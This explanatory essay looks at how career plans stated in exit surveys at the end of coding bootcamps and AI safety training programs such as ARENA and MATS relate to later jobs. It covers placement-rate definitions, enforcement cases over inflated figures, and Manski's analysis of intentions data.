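# Career plans stated at the end of short training programs, and the careers that follow

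## Why programs ask about career plans, and what lies between a plan and a job

Short training programs are courses that prepare people for a new line of work in a few days to about half a year. The best-known example is coding bootcamps, which teach programming intensively to people mostly from other jobs. Newer programs train people for research and policy.

Participants who find a new job usually do so some time after the last class. Organizers and funders want to know sooner whether the program worked, so in the final days they use an exit survey to ask participants what they plan to do next in their careers. Each answer is a stated intention, as distinct from a career move, which is an observed change of job, field or course of study. Anyone who runs, funds or judges a program based on its exit survey is using stated intentions as a substitute for career moves that nobody has seen yet.

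### Kinds of program, and what each is for

An introductory course runs for several weeks, usually part-time, and admits most people who are seriously interested. It is meant to teach the basics of a field and let people find out whether they want to go further. A bootcamp is full-time and teaches the skills that employers test for. In a research fellowship, which lasts a few months, each fellow carries out a project under an experienced researcher. The fellow finishes with a piece of work to show, and the supervisor has seen enough of the fellow's work to decide whether to recommend them.

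Much of the recent argument over whether such programs work comes from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some people in the field do technical research, such as testing what a model can do or studying its inner workings, and others work on law and policy. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022, though one reader thought the new figure was a significant undercount. Interest has grown faster than the field. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs several of the training programs, received 6,000 applications for one 2026 round of SPAR, its mentored research program, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

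All three kinds of program exist in AI safety. ARENA, a four- to five-week bootcamp in London, aims to give people the engineering skills, contacts and confidence to do technical safety work. MATS, a research fellowship, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in a ten-week research phase in mid-2025, according to its *Summer 2025* page. OpenAI is running a longer fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, partly to develop new researchers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges several dozen of these programs on a grid by subject and by how ready applicants should be, with introductory courses near the bottom, ARENA in the middle, and MATS and the company fellowships at the top.

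People move from introductory programs to more advanced ones. ARENA, for example, advertises that some of its alumni became MATS scholars. A plan to "work in AI safety" therefore means different things at different stages. Someone finishing an introductory course may need two more programs and a couple of years to carry it out, while someone finishing a fellowship may have a contract the next month.

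### Why the exit survey is the usual evidence

An exit survey costs almost nothing, and the results are ready the same week. Participants are also more likely to respond while they are still in the room. ARENA surveyed all 26 participants on the last day of its mid-2026 bootcamp, as it had all 29 in the previous cohort. By contrast, when MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 46% replied.

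Workplace trainers also measure immediate reactions more often than later results. *L&D's Struggle With Learning Evaluation* (2019) draws on a survey of 779 people who run workplace training, conducted by their professional body, the Association for Talent Development (ATD). About eight in ten of their organizations measured how learners reacted to a course and what they learned from it. Only 54% checked whether learners used the new skills at work, and 38% looked for an effect on the organization's business or mission. A third said that the more ambitious evaluations cost too much, and 39% lacked access to the data. In a smaller survey, ATD (2023) found 73% reporting that participants did not cooperate when asked for evaluation data. These trainers mostly teach their own colleagues, who are easier to reach than bootcamp graduates scattered across several countries with no obligation to respond.

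So the exit survey is useful, and a program that skipped it would lose information it could never recover. But much still has to happen after the last day before a plan becomes a job.

### The steps from a plan to a career

Between planning to enter a field and having a career there, a person has to apply, get an interview, receive an offer, accept it and then stay. Some of these steps hardly depend on the participant.

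Participants have more control over applying than over any other step between a plan and a job, yet some still drop out at this point. As Sheeran and Webb (2016) write in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, people do not always do what they intend to do. Applying also takes time, which not everyone has. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, most of whom reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and similar activities. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At least three had left stable, well-paid positions while supporting families. Someone with the same intention but no savings might sensibly have stopped much earlier.

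Employers decide who gets interviews and offers. Recruiters now process about 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). In AI safety, one organization told the interviewers for *New talent is coming to AI safety* that it had received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said they routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance immediately. If there is only one post, at least 19 of them will not get it, and nothing in their exit surveys could have distinguished them from the person hired.

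A good program can improve someone's odds at this stage by teaching what the work test covers or by providing a reference the employer trusts, but it cannot create a job opening. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that organizations with money to hire still turned juniors away because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Some large organizations also had internal limits on headcount.

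Accepting an offer is again the participant's decision, but often not a free one. The salary may not cover rent in an expensive city, or a partner may be unable to move. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts people in a separate group if visas, location, funding or timing, rather than a lack of talent, keep them out. Such constraints can prevent people from attending even short courses. Of the 34 applicants ARENA selected for its five-week bootcamp in January 2026, 9 could not attend because of personal circumstances.

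There are better numbers for job offers in general. In *Job Search Behavior among the Employed and Non-Employed*, Faberman, Mueller and colleagues (2021) used a nationally representative American survey from 2013 to 2017 to ask people whether they had received any job offers in the past four weeks and what had become of the best one. A formal offer had been made to 26% of employed people who were looking for work and 34% of unemployed people. Both groups had accepted only about half of their best offers (46% and 49%, respectively).

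A new recruit may not stay in the job, because the employer can run out of money or the work may not suit them. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful.

Someone at any point along this path can answer "yes, I plan to work in this field." ARENA's mid-2026 exit survey separated the stages: of 26 participants, 6 already had confirmed jobs, 6 were in hiring processes, 8 were applying, 5 planned to apply later and 1 was heading for a neighboring field. The first four groups add up to 25 of 26 people, or 96%, who had or wanted a job in AI safety. That total combines people with confirmed jobs and people who had not started applying.

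### Thirty people, step by step

In a hypothetical cohort, thirty people finish a bootcamp that prepares them for a small, competitive field, and all of them answer the exit survey truthfully.

| Step | People remaining | Share of the previous step | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the program | 30 | | |
| Intend to work in the field | 27 | 90% | Three prefer the work they already do |
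| Apply within a year | 21 | 78% | Two win promotions where they are, two return to finish degrees, one has to care for a parent, one keeps putting it off |
| Get an interview | 13 | 62% | Eight receive form rejections or silence |
| Receive an offer | 8 | 62% | Five lose to other candidates or to a hiring freeze |
| Accept and start | 6 | 75% | One cannot get a visa, one has a partner who cannot move |
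| Still in the field a year later | 5 | 83% | One works on a grant that runs out |

The program can truthfully report that 90% of its graduates plan to enter the field, but only 17% of them are in it a year after the jobs began.

Of the 22 people who intended to enter the field and are not in it at the end, none lied about their plans. Six never applied, and only 1 of those 6 fits the usual picture of a good intention that came to nothing. The other 16 tried to enter the field, as they had said they would. Thirteen of them found no employer who would take them, and the other 3 were kept out by a visa, a partner's job and an expired grant.

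The low final figure comes from multiplication. The share of a cohort that ends up in the field is the product of the shares that survive each step:

0.90 × 0.78 × 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.17

None of these is especially bad on its own. If 80% of the people who reached each of the five steps after the intention got through it, which would be a good result for most of the steps, about a third of the 27 people who had the intention would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 9 people).

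The example is too gloomy for some fields. Among employed job-seekers, 26% had an offer within four weeks. If they had the same independent chance in every four-week period, 1 − 0.74⁶, or about 84%, would have at least one offer after six periods. That is an overestimate, since people still looking after five months are probably harder to place than those who have stopped, but offers are clearly not rare. However, these are offers of any job, and the people in the table want jobs in one small field. If the same thirty people were entering a field short of workers, where 90% of applicants got an interview and 90% of those interviewed got an offer, about 11 of them would be in the field at the end instead of 5. The exit survey result would be 90% in both cases, because the participants have the same plans and the survey doesn't measure the labor market.

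The table also assumes that the three people who don't intend to enter the field never do, but in a real cohort some might. In data from Faberman and colleagues, about 5% of employed people who were not looking for work received a formal offer within four weeks, and some of them took it.

### Three questions

People who argue about whether a program works are often arguing about different things. It helps to take three questions separately.

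Whether a career plan predicts a later job is a forecasting question. If 27 people say they intend to enter the field and 3 say they do not, how many of the 27 will enter it, and are they more likely to do so than the 3? Researchers can answer this using records of what earlier participants planned and then did, without assessing the program's merits.

Whether the program caused the job depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the program. A plan can be an excellent predictor of a job even if the program contributed nothing. The six ARENA participants with confirmed jobs are the clearest case. Their plans were very likely to come true, but ARENA notes that all six offers were confirmed before the bootcamp started. ARENA also describes two participants as "counterfactual placements" because their hiring processes began through the program,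 although neither process had produced a job by the last day. A program can also lead to a job that no plan predicted, as when someone leaves with no plan to change career but does so two years later through a friend made on the course.

Nobody can observe what participants would have done without a program, and most programs have made little effort to estimate it. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 AI safety programs and found none that had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those that discussed the question had asked participants for their own opinion. Kairos, for instance, attributes a large fraction of its alumni's jobs mainly to its own efforts, partly because of surveys before and after its programs and partly because many of these people had dealt with no other program. This is some evidence, but people who seek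 out a program in a field are also the people who might have found another way into it.

Suppose that three of the five people at the bottom of the table would have got there without the bootcamp. The program then caused two career moves, and their value depends on who would otherwise have been hired. Thomas-Walters says a program can claim to have enlarged a field only if the employer would not have hired someone equally good anyway. With 670 applicants for a post, an equally good runner-up seems likely. But the interviewers for *New talent is coming to AI safety* also heard of posts that stayed empty for months despite hundreds of applications, which suggests that employers, rightly or wrongly, did not think the applicants were good enough. A program that trains someone who can fill one of these posts adds more than a program that trains the twentieth strong candidate for a job, but the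 two graduates would give the same answer on an exit survey.

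## Deciding what counts as a career move: lessons from coding bootcamps

Someone has to decide what counts as carrying out a career plan before anyone can check whether participants did so. One graduate takes a three-month contract, another a part-time job, and another a place on a further course. If a program decides which of these to count after seeing the results, it has an obvious reason to count them all.

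Coding bootcamps have had to decide publicly what counts as a career move. Students pay them thousands of dollars hoping to get a programming job, so many bootcamps advertise a placement rate, the share of a defined group of graduates who hold a qualifying job by a set date. Regulators have challenged some of these rates, and several schools have agreed on common rules for calculating them.

### Five choices, and how bootcamps made them

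To calculate a placement rate, a program has to decide which jobs count, how many hours and months of work they must offer, by what date a graduate must have one, whom to include in the denominator (the group the percentage is based on), and who decides unclear cases. Official statistics have been little help. In 2011 RTI, a research contractor, reported that the US education statistics agency had not yet developed a method for calculating placement rates. Colleges had to disclose whatever rate their accreditors or states required.

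The Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR), a nonprofit whose members are bootcamps, has written much more detailed rules. CIRR's *Standard* sorts graduates into these groups:

| Group | Outcome | What the school must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Full-time employee in the field | Proof of at least 30 hours a week, in a job that is permanent, at-will or longer than six months |
| 1B | Full-time apprenticeship, internship or contract in the field | Proof of at least 30 hours a week for three to six months |
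| 1C | Short-term, part-time or freelance work in the field, or a job of unknown length | Proof of 150 hours of work, or a LinkedIn profile if the length is unknown |
| 1D | New company or venture | The graduate's statement that they are doing this full-time instead of looking for a job |
| 2A–2C | Job in another field, higher education, or not looking for health, family or personal reasons | Proof of the job, or the graduate's statement |
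| 3 | Still looking for a job in the field | Nothing, since this is the default |
| 4 | Could not contact | A record of at least four attempts by two different means |
| Excluded | Did not intend to look for such a job, or cannot legally work in the country of study | Answers to a survey at the start of the course |

Under CIRR's rules, a job counts only if it is paid and the graduate has accepted the offer. It is "in the field" if it requires the skills the school taught or has a title that US government statisticians put in a relevant occupation. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes a civil engineering firm that hired a computer science graduate to be "essentially an evangelist" for AI. Whether he would count under these rules depends on whether someone will state that the job needs what he studied.

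The headline rate, "employed in-field," includes every outcome in group 1. So 150 hours of freelance work (about four weeks at full time) or a start-up with no customers counts as much as a permanent job. This distorts the rate only slightly where such outcomes are rare. At Codesmith, a bootcamp that reports through CIRR, 70.1% of the full-time graduates of 2022 were employed in-field 180 days after finishing, and 66.1% were in group 1A. At other schools, the gap between the two figures has been much wider.

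CIRR originally counted only job offers made within 180 days. For 2022–23 it accepted reports at either 180 or 360 days, as a first step toward a full year. CIRR's *Real Data From Schools Committed to Transparency* explains the change as a way to give a clearer view of the current hiring market. Either date is defensible, but the choice greatly affects the reported employment rate. Of the same Codesmith graduates, 37.8% were employed in-field after 90 days, 70.1% after 180 and 81.0% after 360. Because a school can get a higher rate by lengthening the period without improving anything, a program that changes its date should publish the old and new figures side by side for a while, as Codesmith did.

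Bootcamps can also move the starting date. Codesmith keeps some graduates on for about three months as paid teaching assistants, called fellows, and treats them as graduating when that contract ends. This in effect gives them three more months to find a job.

CIRR is strictest about the denominator. Around the deadline for a full refund, the school asks students whether they may legally work in the country and why they enrolled. It can exclude those who plan to stay with their current employer, go on to further education or learn for their own enrichment. It must send the answers to an auditor by the third day of class. Under CIRR's *Standard*, students can correct a mistake on the form but can't later change their stated intent, because a school might otherwise encourage them to do so "in order to hide poor outcomes."

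Someone who finishes the course, gives up on programming and goes back to teaching therefore counts against the school. Codesmith complains that this is inflexible, and it may be unfair for that person. But an exit survey would be a bad place to ask whether students are looking for programming work, because by the last day a student with poor prospects may sincerely say they no longer are. An AI safety program that wants to leave out people who never meant to change careers should identify them when they arrive.

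CIRR advertises that its members report "100% of student outcomes." They do publish the share of students they exclude, but the headline rate leaves these people out, along with those who never graduated. In Codesmith's 2022 report, 94.9% of full-time students graduated within one and a half times the normal course length, 96.7% had intended to look for programming work, and 70.1% of the graduates in the count had it after 180 days. If nobody else took such a job, the rate over everyone who enrolled is

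0.949 × 0.967 × 0.701 ≈ 0.64

The fall from 70% to 64% is small because few people dropped out or were left out of the count. It could be larger at other bootcamps. A fact sheet from Flatiron School (2021), in the format California requires, lists 57 people who began a program in 2020, of whom 45 finished within the same limit. Any rate based on graduates would leave out the other 12.

Finally, someone has to check the reported jobs. CIRR requires an outside audit and documents for each job, but it lets the school choose which job to report for a graduate who has had several. It also accepts LinkedIn profiles for people who don't reply. McComis (2019) proposed to the US Department of Education that state governors certify placement from wage records or similar data, using employment in the second quarter after a student finishes. The school would then no longer decide which job counts. But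 wage records work poorly for a small field because they show a person's employer and pay, not whether the work was AI safety.

### The enforcement cases

In October 2017 Flatiron School agreed to pay $375,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had advertised misleadingly and operated without a license. The school had claimed on its website that 98.5% of graduates found employment. Johnson (2017) explains in *Who's Holding Coding Bootcamp Accountability Accountable?* that this figure counted full-time jobs, contract and freelance work, and jobs lasting less than 12 weeks, such as internships. According to HTML Goodies' *Flatiron School Fined $375,000 Over Student Employment Claims*, 58% of in-person students found full-time jobs.

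Flatiron's 98.5% figure came from a report that outside accountants had checked and that broke the jobs down by type. A spokesperson said the attorney general had found nothing wrong with the data. The school's mistake was to put the most flattering total on its website and leave the explanation in the report. CIRR addresses this by designating one "canonical" number in each report, which a school must make the most prominent figure in its advertising.

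In the summer before the settlement, Flatiron announced that 97% of its "job-seeking" students had found work. Campus Technology's *Jobs Report* (2017) puts that group at about 310 of some 460 graduates, so the rate among all graduates would be about two-thirds. Many of the other 150 may have had good reasons not to look for a job, but a program that records students' intentions on the first day can distinguish them from people who looked and gave up.

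The case of BloomTech, known until 2022 as Lambda School, was more serious. Most of its students paid through income-share agreements, under which they owed 17% of their income once they earned over $50,000 a year in a related job. The company therefore had a precise definition of a qualifying job, with money attached to it. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out what the school advertised and what it told investors:

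| Audience and period | Placement rate |
|---|---|
| The public, 2017 to 2019 | 86% hired within six months |
| The public, from 2019 | At least 71% |
| Investors | Consistently closer to 50% |
| 2020 graduates, as measured in the first half of 2021 | About 30% |

The bureau found that the investor reports used more accurate methods, and that the chief executive, Austen Allred, had tweeted about a cohort with 100% placement and later acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student. BloomTech and Allred neither admitted nor denied the findings. The bureau ordered Allred to pay $100,000 and barred him from student lending for ten years. It permanently banned the company from consumer lending and set its penalty at $64,235, after taking off more than $4.9 million because the company could not pay.

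Different definitions may explain some of the gap between 86% and 50%, but the bureau called the public statistics "expressly false or misleading." A funder can therefore ask for the figures that a program's own managers use to plan next year's budget.

The definitions in an outcomes report matter even when the report has been audited, because an accountant can confirm that a percentage follows from its definition without confirming that the definition is sensible. In its *Letter from the CEO & 2021 Outcomes Report*, BloomTech claimed that "a full 90%" of its 2021 graduates had landed jobs, and an accounting firm had examined the company's assertions. In the accompanying report, BloomTech calculated its results over what it called addressable populations. For one result, that population was 599 people who had been looking for jobs and had found them.

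A bootcamp can even calculate its placement rate using only graduates who found relevant work. Practicum's *Outcomes Report 2022* advertises that 87% of its bootcamp graduates find a technology job within six months, and gives the source as a survey of 1,613 alumni who "reported working in a field relevant to their training." If those alumni are the denominator, the 87% measures how quickly employed graduates found their jobs, and prospective students cannot use it to estimate their chance of finding one.

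A placement rate can also include people who already had their jobs when they enrolled. New York's attorney general alleged that DeVry University, a for-profit university, had advertised 90% placement when most of the students it counted were already working full-time when they enrolled, Higher Ed Dive reported. DeVry settled for $2.75 million without admitting guilt. Bootcamps have a milder version of this problem. In a study with the bootcamp provider 2U, Gallup found that 48% of graduates worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics a year after finishing, up 31 percentage points from 17% when they enrolled.

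The six ARENA participants whose job offers predated the bootcamp belong in a count of alumni working in AI safety, but not in a count of career moves made since the program began.

### The same course in a different job market

Even a well-defined, honestly reported job placement rate depends on how many employers are hiring. Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, according to Hollingsworth and Forster. Of the Codesmith students who graduated in the first half of that year, 80.1% were employed in-field within 180 days. The full-time rate for the whole year was 70.1%. If the two halves were about the same size, only around 60% of second-half graduates had found such work by the same deadline, and a change in teaching is unlikely to explain a 20-point drop in six months.

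The decline continued in 2023. The first four rows of this table, from Codesmith's *Early Look*, describe offers that graduates accepted during each year. The last row describes people who graduated in each year, and its 2023 figure comes from Codesmith's *Against the Odds* (2025).

| Codesmith | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to an accepted offer | 96.5 | 126 |
| Median number of interviews before accepting | 23 | 15 |
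| Median base salary | $130,000 | $114,700 |
| Base salary at the 25th percentile | $114,500 | $91,000 |
| Full-time graduates employed in-field within about 12 months | 81.0% | 70.1% |

The percentage for 2023 graduates after twelve months happened to be the same as the percentage for 2022 graduates after six. Someone who compared the two headline figures without checking how long after graduation each was measured would see no change.

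The part-time course's figures have the same problem with the denominator. Codesmith reported that 80.2% of its 2022 part-time graduates were employed in-field after 360 days, compared with 60.0% for 2023. But the school explains that 23.5% of the 2023 group were not looking for such a job, often because they stayed where they already worked. Without them the rate would be 60.0 ÷ 76.5, or about 78%. The 2022 figure would need the same adjustment before the two years could be compared.

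Codesmith attributes the 2023 results to the market, not to the skills its graduates had learned. The school has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it, since the school added machine learning to the curriculum only in 2024, after these people had left. Codesmith may also have grown by admitting people who were harder to place, which could account for part of the fall. It counted 1,152 graduates in 2023, and its 2022 reports included 836.

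Later reports suggest that the trouble extends well beyond one school. *From bootcamp to bust* (2025), a Reuters story carried by The Star, opens with a would-be software engineer who had applied for more than 600 jobs over 50 weeks. Hollingsworth and Forster report an Associated Press analysis in which about 7.1% of recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering were unemployed by September 2026, while graduates in philosophy and art history had higher employment rates. The computing graduates had university degrees, so the content of a bootcamp can't explain their difficulties. The article blames both AI, which now does more of the coding at large companies, and the number of students who enrolled during the boom.

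Chance also moves the rate, especially in small groups. Codesmith's cohorts in early 2022 had between 17 and 36 graduates, and their placement rates ranged from 65% to 95%. For a cohort of 30 in which each person independently has an 80% chance of a job, the standard deviation of the placement rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 percentage points. Two standard deviations either side of 80% gives a range of roughly 65% to 95%, which is the range Codesmith saw. Most AI safety cohorts are no larger than this. If one of them places 70% and the next 85%, the organizers should be slow to credit the new curriculum.

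A recent placement rate is still useful to someone deciding whether to enroll, because they will be looking for a job in much the same market. But it is a poor measure of course quality. A school that placed 65% of its graduates in 2023 may well have taught better than one that placed 80% in early 2022. It is fairer to compare programs with similar students in the same months, using the same definition of placement, but this has become harder to do for bootcamps. Codesmith, which joined CIRR's board in 2022, acknowledges that fewer programs report than in the past. The schools that still report may also be the ones with the best results.

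### The hard cases in AI safety

AI safety programs can borrow a good deal from CIRR, but not its test for whether a job is in the field. Making models more powerful takes the same engineering skills that ARENA teaches for safety research. If a job counts whenever it uses what the program taught, then a graduate who goes to work on making models more powerful counts as a success. A safety program has to ask what the work is for, which often isn't clear from a job title.

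The results should have a separate row for graduates who go into "capabilities work," which is research that makes AI systems more powerful. Some readers will think such a move does harm, while others will think the person may come back to safety with valuable experience. If the program files it under "other jobs," readers can't distinguish it from a move into an unrelated job such as nursing.

People disagree for a related reason about whether to count safety work at a company that also builds frontier models, the most capable of their time. Some would count it because these companies have the systems that most need to be made safe, while critics argue that the work helps a company build and sell dangerous systems sooner. No definition will settle this, but the program can record the role and the employer separately and publish the rate with and without these jobs.

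Mixed roles need a clear rule, because someone who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably may be making it both safer and more useful. One option is to count a role as safety work if the graduate's description of the past month suggests that they spent more than half of their working time on preventing harm. This is crude, but two people applying it would usually agree.

CIRR's tests of hours and months work well for independent research on a grant. A grant that pays for at least 30 hours a week for more than six months is comparable to a job of the same length, and a three-month grant belongs with the short contracts. Unpaid research wouldn't count, just as Codesmith doesn't count unpaid open-source programming. The program should also record who pays. A foundation that funds both a program and its graduates' grants can raise the placement rate itself, much as a bootcamp can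 by hiring its own graduates. CIRR reports list the share of graduates hired by their own school separately. At Codesmith, it was 2.7% for the 2022 full-time graduates after 180 days, not including the fellows.

CIRR's categories don't settle how to treat a second fellowship. If it is paid and lasts three months, it resembles a contract, which counts, but if it is mainly training, it resembles further education, which does not. The answer should depend on the program the person is leaving. An introductory course exists partly to get people into research fellowships, so admission to one is a success. Someone who goes straight from one research fellowship to another may not have found a job. In both cases the move needs a separate row and a follow-up after the next program ends. Otherwise a person could go through three programs in two years, count as a success for the first two, and still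 have no job.

CIRR counts a doctorate as non-employment, which makes sense for a school that trains programmers but would be odd for one that trains researchers. A doctorate lasts for years, often pays a stipend and, in a research field, consists largely of the work that the program is meant to lead to. A reasonable rule is to count a doctorate if its topic is in AI safety and the student either began it or switched to that topic after the program started. A participant who arrived in the second year of a safety doctorate and then went back to it hasn't made a career move.

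Even careful rules will leave some cases unclear. Staff who know the graduate and are about to apply for a grant should not decide these cases alone. Two people, at least one of them from outside the program, can independently code each case from a short description and report how often they disagreed. The program can also adapt CIRR's deadline by sending its definitions and list of participants to a funder or another outsider in the first week. This takes one email and makes any later change to the definitions visible.

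### One cohort under three definitions

Suppose 40 people start an AI safety fellowship, and the organizers find out what all of them are doing six months after it ends. None of them had a safety job beforehand. In this table, "yes" means a person counts as placed, "no" means they are in the denominator but do not count as placed, and "left out" means they are not in the calculation.

| Situation after six months | People | Strict | Middle | Loose |
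|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety job at a nonprofit, university or government body | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-term safety job at a company that builds frontier models | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Full-time safety research on a four-month grant | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Second fellowship | 6 | no | no | yes |
| New doctorate on a safety topic | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Capabilities job | 3 | no | no | yes |
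| Still looking for a safety job | 8 | no | no | no |
| Gave up looking | 3 | no | no | left out |
| Said on the first day that they did not intend to move | 2 | no | left out | left out |
| Left the fellowship early | 4 | no | left out | left out |
| **Placement rate** | 40 | **8/40 = 20%** | **12/34 = 35%** | **23/31 = 74%** |

The strict definition counts only long-term safety jobs, as a share of everyone who started the program. The middle one is close to CIRR's and treats fellowships and doctorates as further study. The loose one counts any job or training that involves AI, as a share of graduates who were "seeking opportunities" at the time of the survey. A program could accurately report any of the three resulting rates.

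Most of the difference here comes from what counts as a placement. The strict list of jobs with the loose denominator would give a rate of 8/31, or 26%, compared with 23/40, or 58%, for the loose list with the strict denominator. Flatiron similarly arrived at its 98.5% by combining many kinds of work in one total.

The date of the count can matter nearly as much. If three of the eight people still looking and two of the six in a second fellowship find long-term safety jobs within the next six months, and nobody loses one, the strict rate rises from 20% to 33%. A funder who has the first two columns of the table for both dates can calculate any of these rates, including one that counts the three capabilities jobs as a loss.

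## Asking participants about their plans

Once a program has decided what counts as a career move, it can ask participants how likely they are to make one. Most programs ask more vaguely whether participants plan to work in the field, or how confident they are about it on a scale from 1 to 10. Few ask for the percent chance that the participant will hold a defined job by a stated date.

Suppose three people finish an AI safety bootcamp and answer all three questions honestly:

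| Situation on the last day | Do you plan to work in AI safety? | How confident are you that it is the right field for you? | Chance of a full-time safety job in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has reached a final interview | Yes | 8 | 60% |
| Has applied widely and heard nothing | Yes | 9 | 25% |
| Has two years of a degree left | Yes | 9 | 5% |

All three give the same answer to the first question. On the second, the person closest to a job ranks lowest, because someone can be sure that a field suits them without having any prospect of work in it. Only the percentages can be added up to give a forecast. Their sum is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.9, so the program should expect about one of the three to have a job.

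### How much a "yes" narrows things down

The economist Charles Manski worked out how much researchers can learn from a yes-or-no question if everyone answers it as well as possible. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski 1989), a working paper published as an article the next year, assumes that respondents know their true chance of doing something, and that they say yes if it is above one half and no if it is below.

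Let p be the share who say yes. Each of these people has a chance of between 1/2 and 1, so at least half of them should go on to do it, and possibly all. Each person who says no has a chance of between 0 and 1/2. The lowest and highest rates for the whole group are therefore

lowest: p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2

highest: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = p/2 + 1/2

The gap between the two is always one half, whatever p is. In Manski's example, everyone has a 51% chance of doing what they are asked about. They all say yes, which is the best prediction each of them can make, and 49% of them don't do it.

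So a shortfall between plans and outcomes doesn't show that people lied or deceived themselves. Manski criticizes two demographers for overlooking this. In a survey of American women, 40.5% intended at the end of 1970 to have more children, and 34.0% had more in the next five years. The demographers tried to explain why the women had guessed wrong. But when 40.5% intend to have more children, perfect forecasting is consistent with anywhere between 20% and 70% of the women having them.

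The bounds also depend on people's luck being largely independent. If one event affects everyone, such as a hiring freeze across the field, the result can fall outside the bounds even if everyone's forecast was reasonable. Chance also matters in small groups, as it does for placement rates. If 28 people each have a 50% chance of getting a job, it would not be surprising if 9 got one instead of the expected 14.

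Real respondents don't always predict their behavior as well as Manski's ideal ones. He tested the bounds on a national survey of Americans from the high school class of 1972, who said in the fall of 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Among the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses, which puts the share who would actually take them between 22% and 72%. The actual share was 33%. But of the 1,929 men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, only 16% were, while at least half of ideal respondents would have been. Manski could see no obvious event that would explain this and declined to guess at a cause.

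People may also be worse at predicting when they will do something than whether they will. Among women who intended to have more children, only 41% of those who meant to have the next one within two years did so, compared with 29% of those who said they would wait longer. So p/2 is not a safe minimum for a program to promise a funder, particularly by a fixed date.

### What ARENA asked

ARENA surveyed all 29 participants on the last day of ARENA 7.0, its bootcamp of early 2026. According to the summary of its report, 4 were in hiring processes for technical AI safety jobs, and 24 more were applying for full-time ones or planning to. The remaining participant already worked on AI alignment part-time and did not plan to go full-time. If the other 28 had been predicting that they would get a job, p would be 28/29, or 97%, and Manski's bounds would run from 48% to 98%, so between 14 and 28 of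 the 29 should get one.

But ARENA asked about applying, and people often apply for jobs they probably won't get. A participant with a 10% chance of getting any safety job within a year can truthfully say that they are applying. So the lower bound of 48% doesn't hold for the share who are hired, and the survey alone is consistent with any number of participants getting jobs, including none.

The answers are more reliable as a prediction of applying, because at least 18 of the 29 participants (62%) had already started. The body of the report lists 14 who were applying and 4 in hiring processes.

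The body of the report doesn't quite agree with the summary. It has 11 people planning to apply, which together with the 14 and the 4 makes 29 and leaves no room for the part-time researcher. One person hardly changes the result, but the mismatch shows a weakness in the categories, which overlap. At ARENA 6.0, ARENA counted 4 people with confirmed jobs, 15 applying and 8 planning to apply, which adds up to the whole cohort of 27. But the ARENA 6.0 summary shows that one of the 4 with jobs was also applying or planning to, and that one participant was in none of the groups, so the three groups contained 26 different people.

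The four surveys compare as follows once such overlaps are removed. The figures for ARENA 4.0 and 5.0 come from ARENA's 2024 report and its report on the spring 2025 bootcamp.

| Bootcamp | People | Confirmed safety jobs | Had a job, or were applying or planning to | Confidence that AI safety is the right field, first and last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, fall 2024 | 33 | 4 | 28 (85%) | 7.7 → 8.2 |
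| 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 8 | 27 (96%) | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| 6.0, fall 2025 | 27 | 4 | 26 (96%) | 7.7 → 8.4 |
| 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | None reported | 28 (97%) | 8.3 → 8.7 |

The mid-2026 bootcamp's total, 25 of 26, continues the pattern. The total has stayed just below 100% since 2025, while the number of confirmed jobs, which it is supposed to predict, has gone from 8 to 4, to none reported, to 6. The total therefore isn't much use for telling one cohort from another.

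The number of confirmed jobs also doesn't show which bootcamp was best. ARENA 5.0 had a high count mostly because of whom it admitted. Most of the 8 people with jobs at the end had their offers before the program began, and many of them wanted the training to do those jobs better. The cohort included 11 people who had or were working toward doctorates and 8 who already did alignment research.

### Ratings out of ten

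ARENA also asks participants, on the first and last days, how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them. The average has risen every time, by between 0.4 and 0.7 points. At ARENA 7.0 it went from 8.3 to 8.7. Over 29 people, that is a total of about 12 points, which could mean that a dozen people each moved up by one point or that three people each moved up by four. These would be very different results for a program meant to change people's careers, so ARENA should publish the individual changes as well as the average.

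A higher average doesn't always mean that a program helped its participants more, either. Two participants in ARENA 4.0 became less sure that the field was right for them. ARENA counted this as a benefit, since people who would have been unhappy in the work found out early. A reader replied that five weeks with all expenses paid is not an especially cheap way to find out. If the bootcamp had helped more people in this way, its average would have been lower.

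The larger difficulty is that a rating such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) reviews evidence that people differ substantially in what they mean by phrases such as "very likely." Ratings from 1 to 10 have the same problem unless the program says what each number stands for, because one person's 7 may be another's 9. The same person's standard can also shift during a course. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said that their before-and-after skill ratings understated their progress, because at the start they hadn't known how much there was to learn. Similarly, someone who knew little about AI safety jobs on the first day may mean something different by an 8 on the last day.

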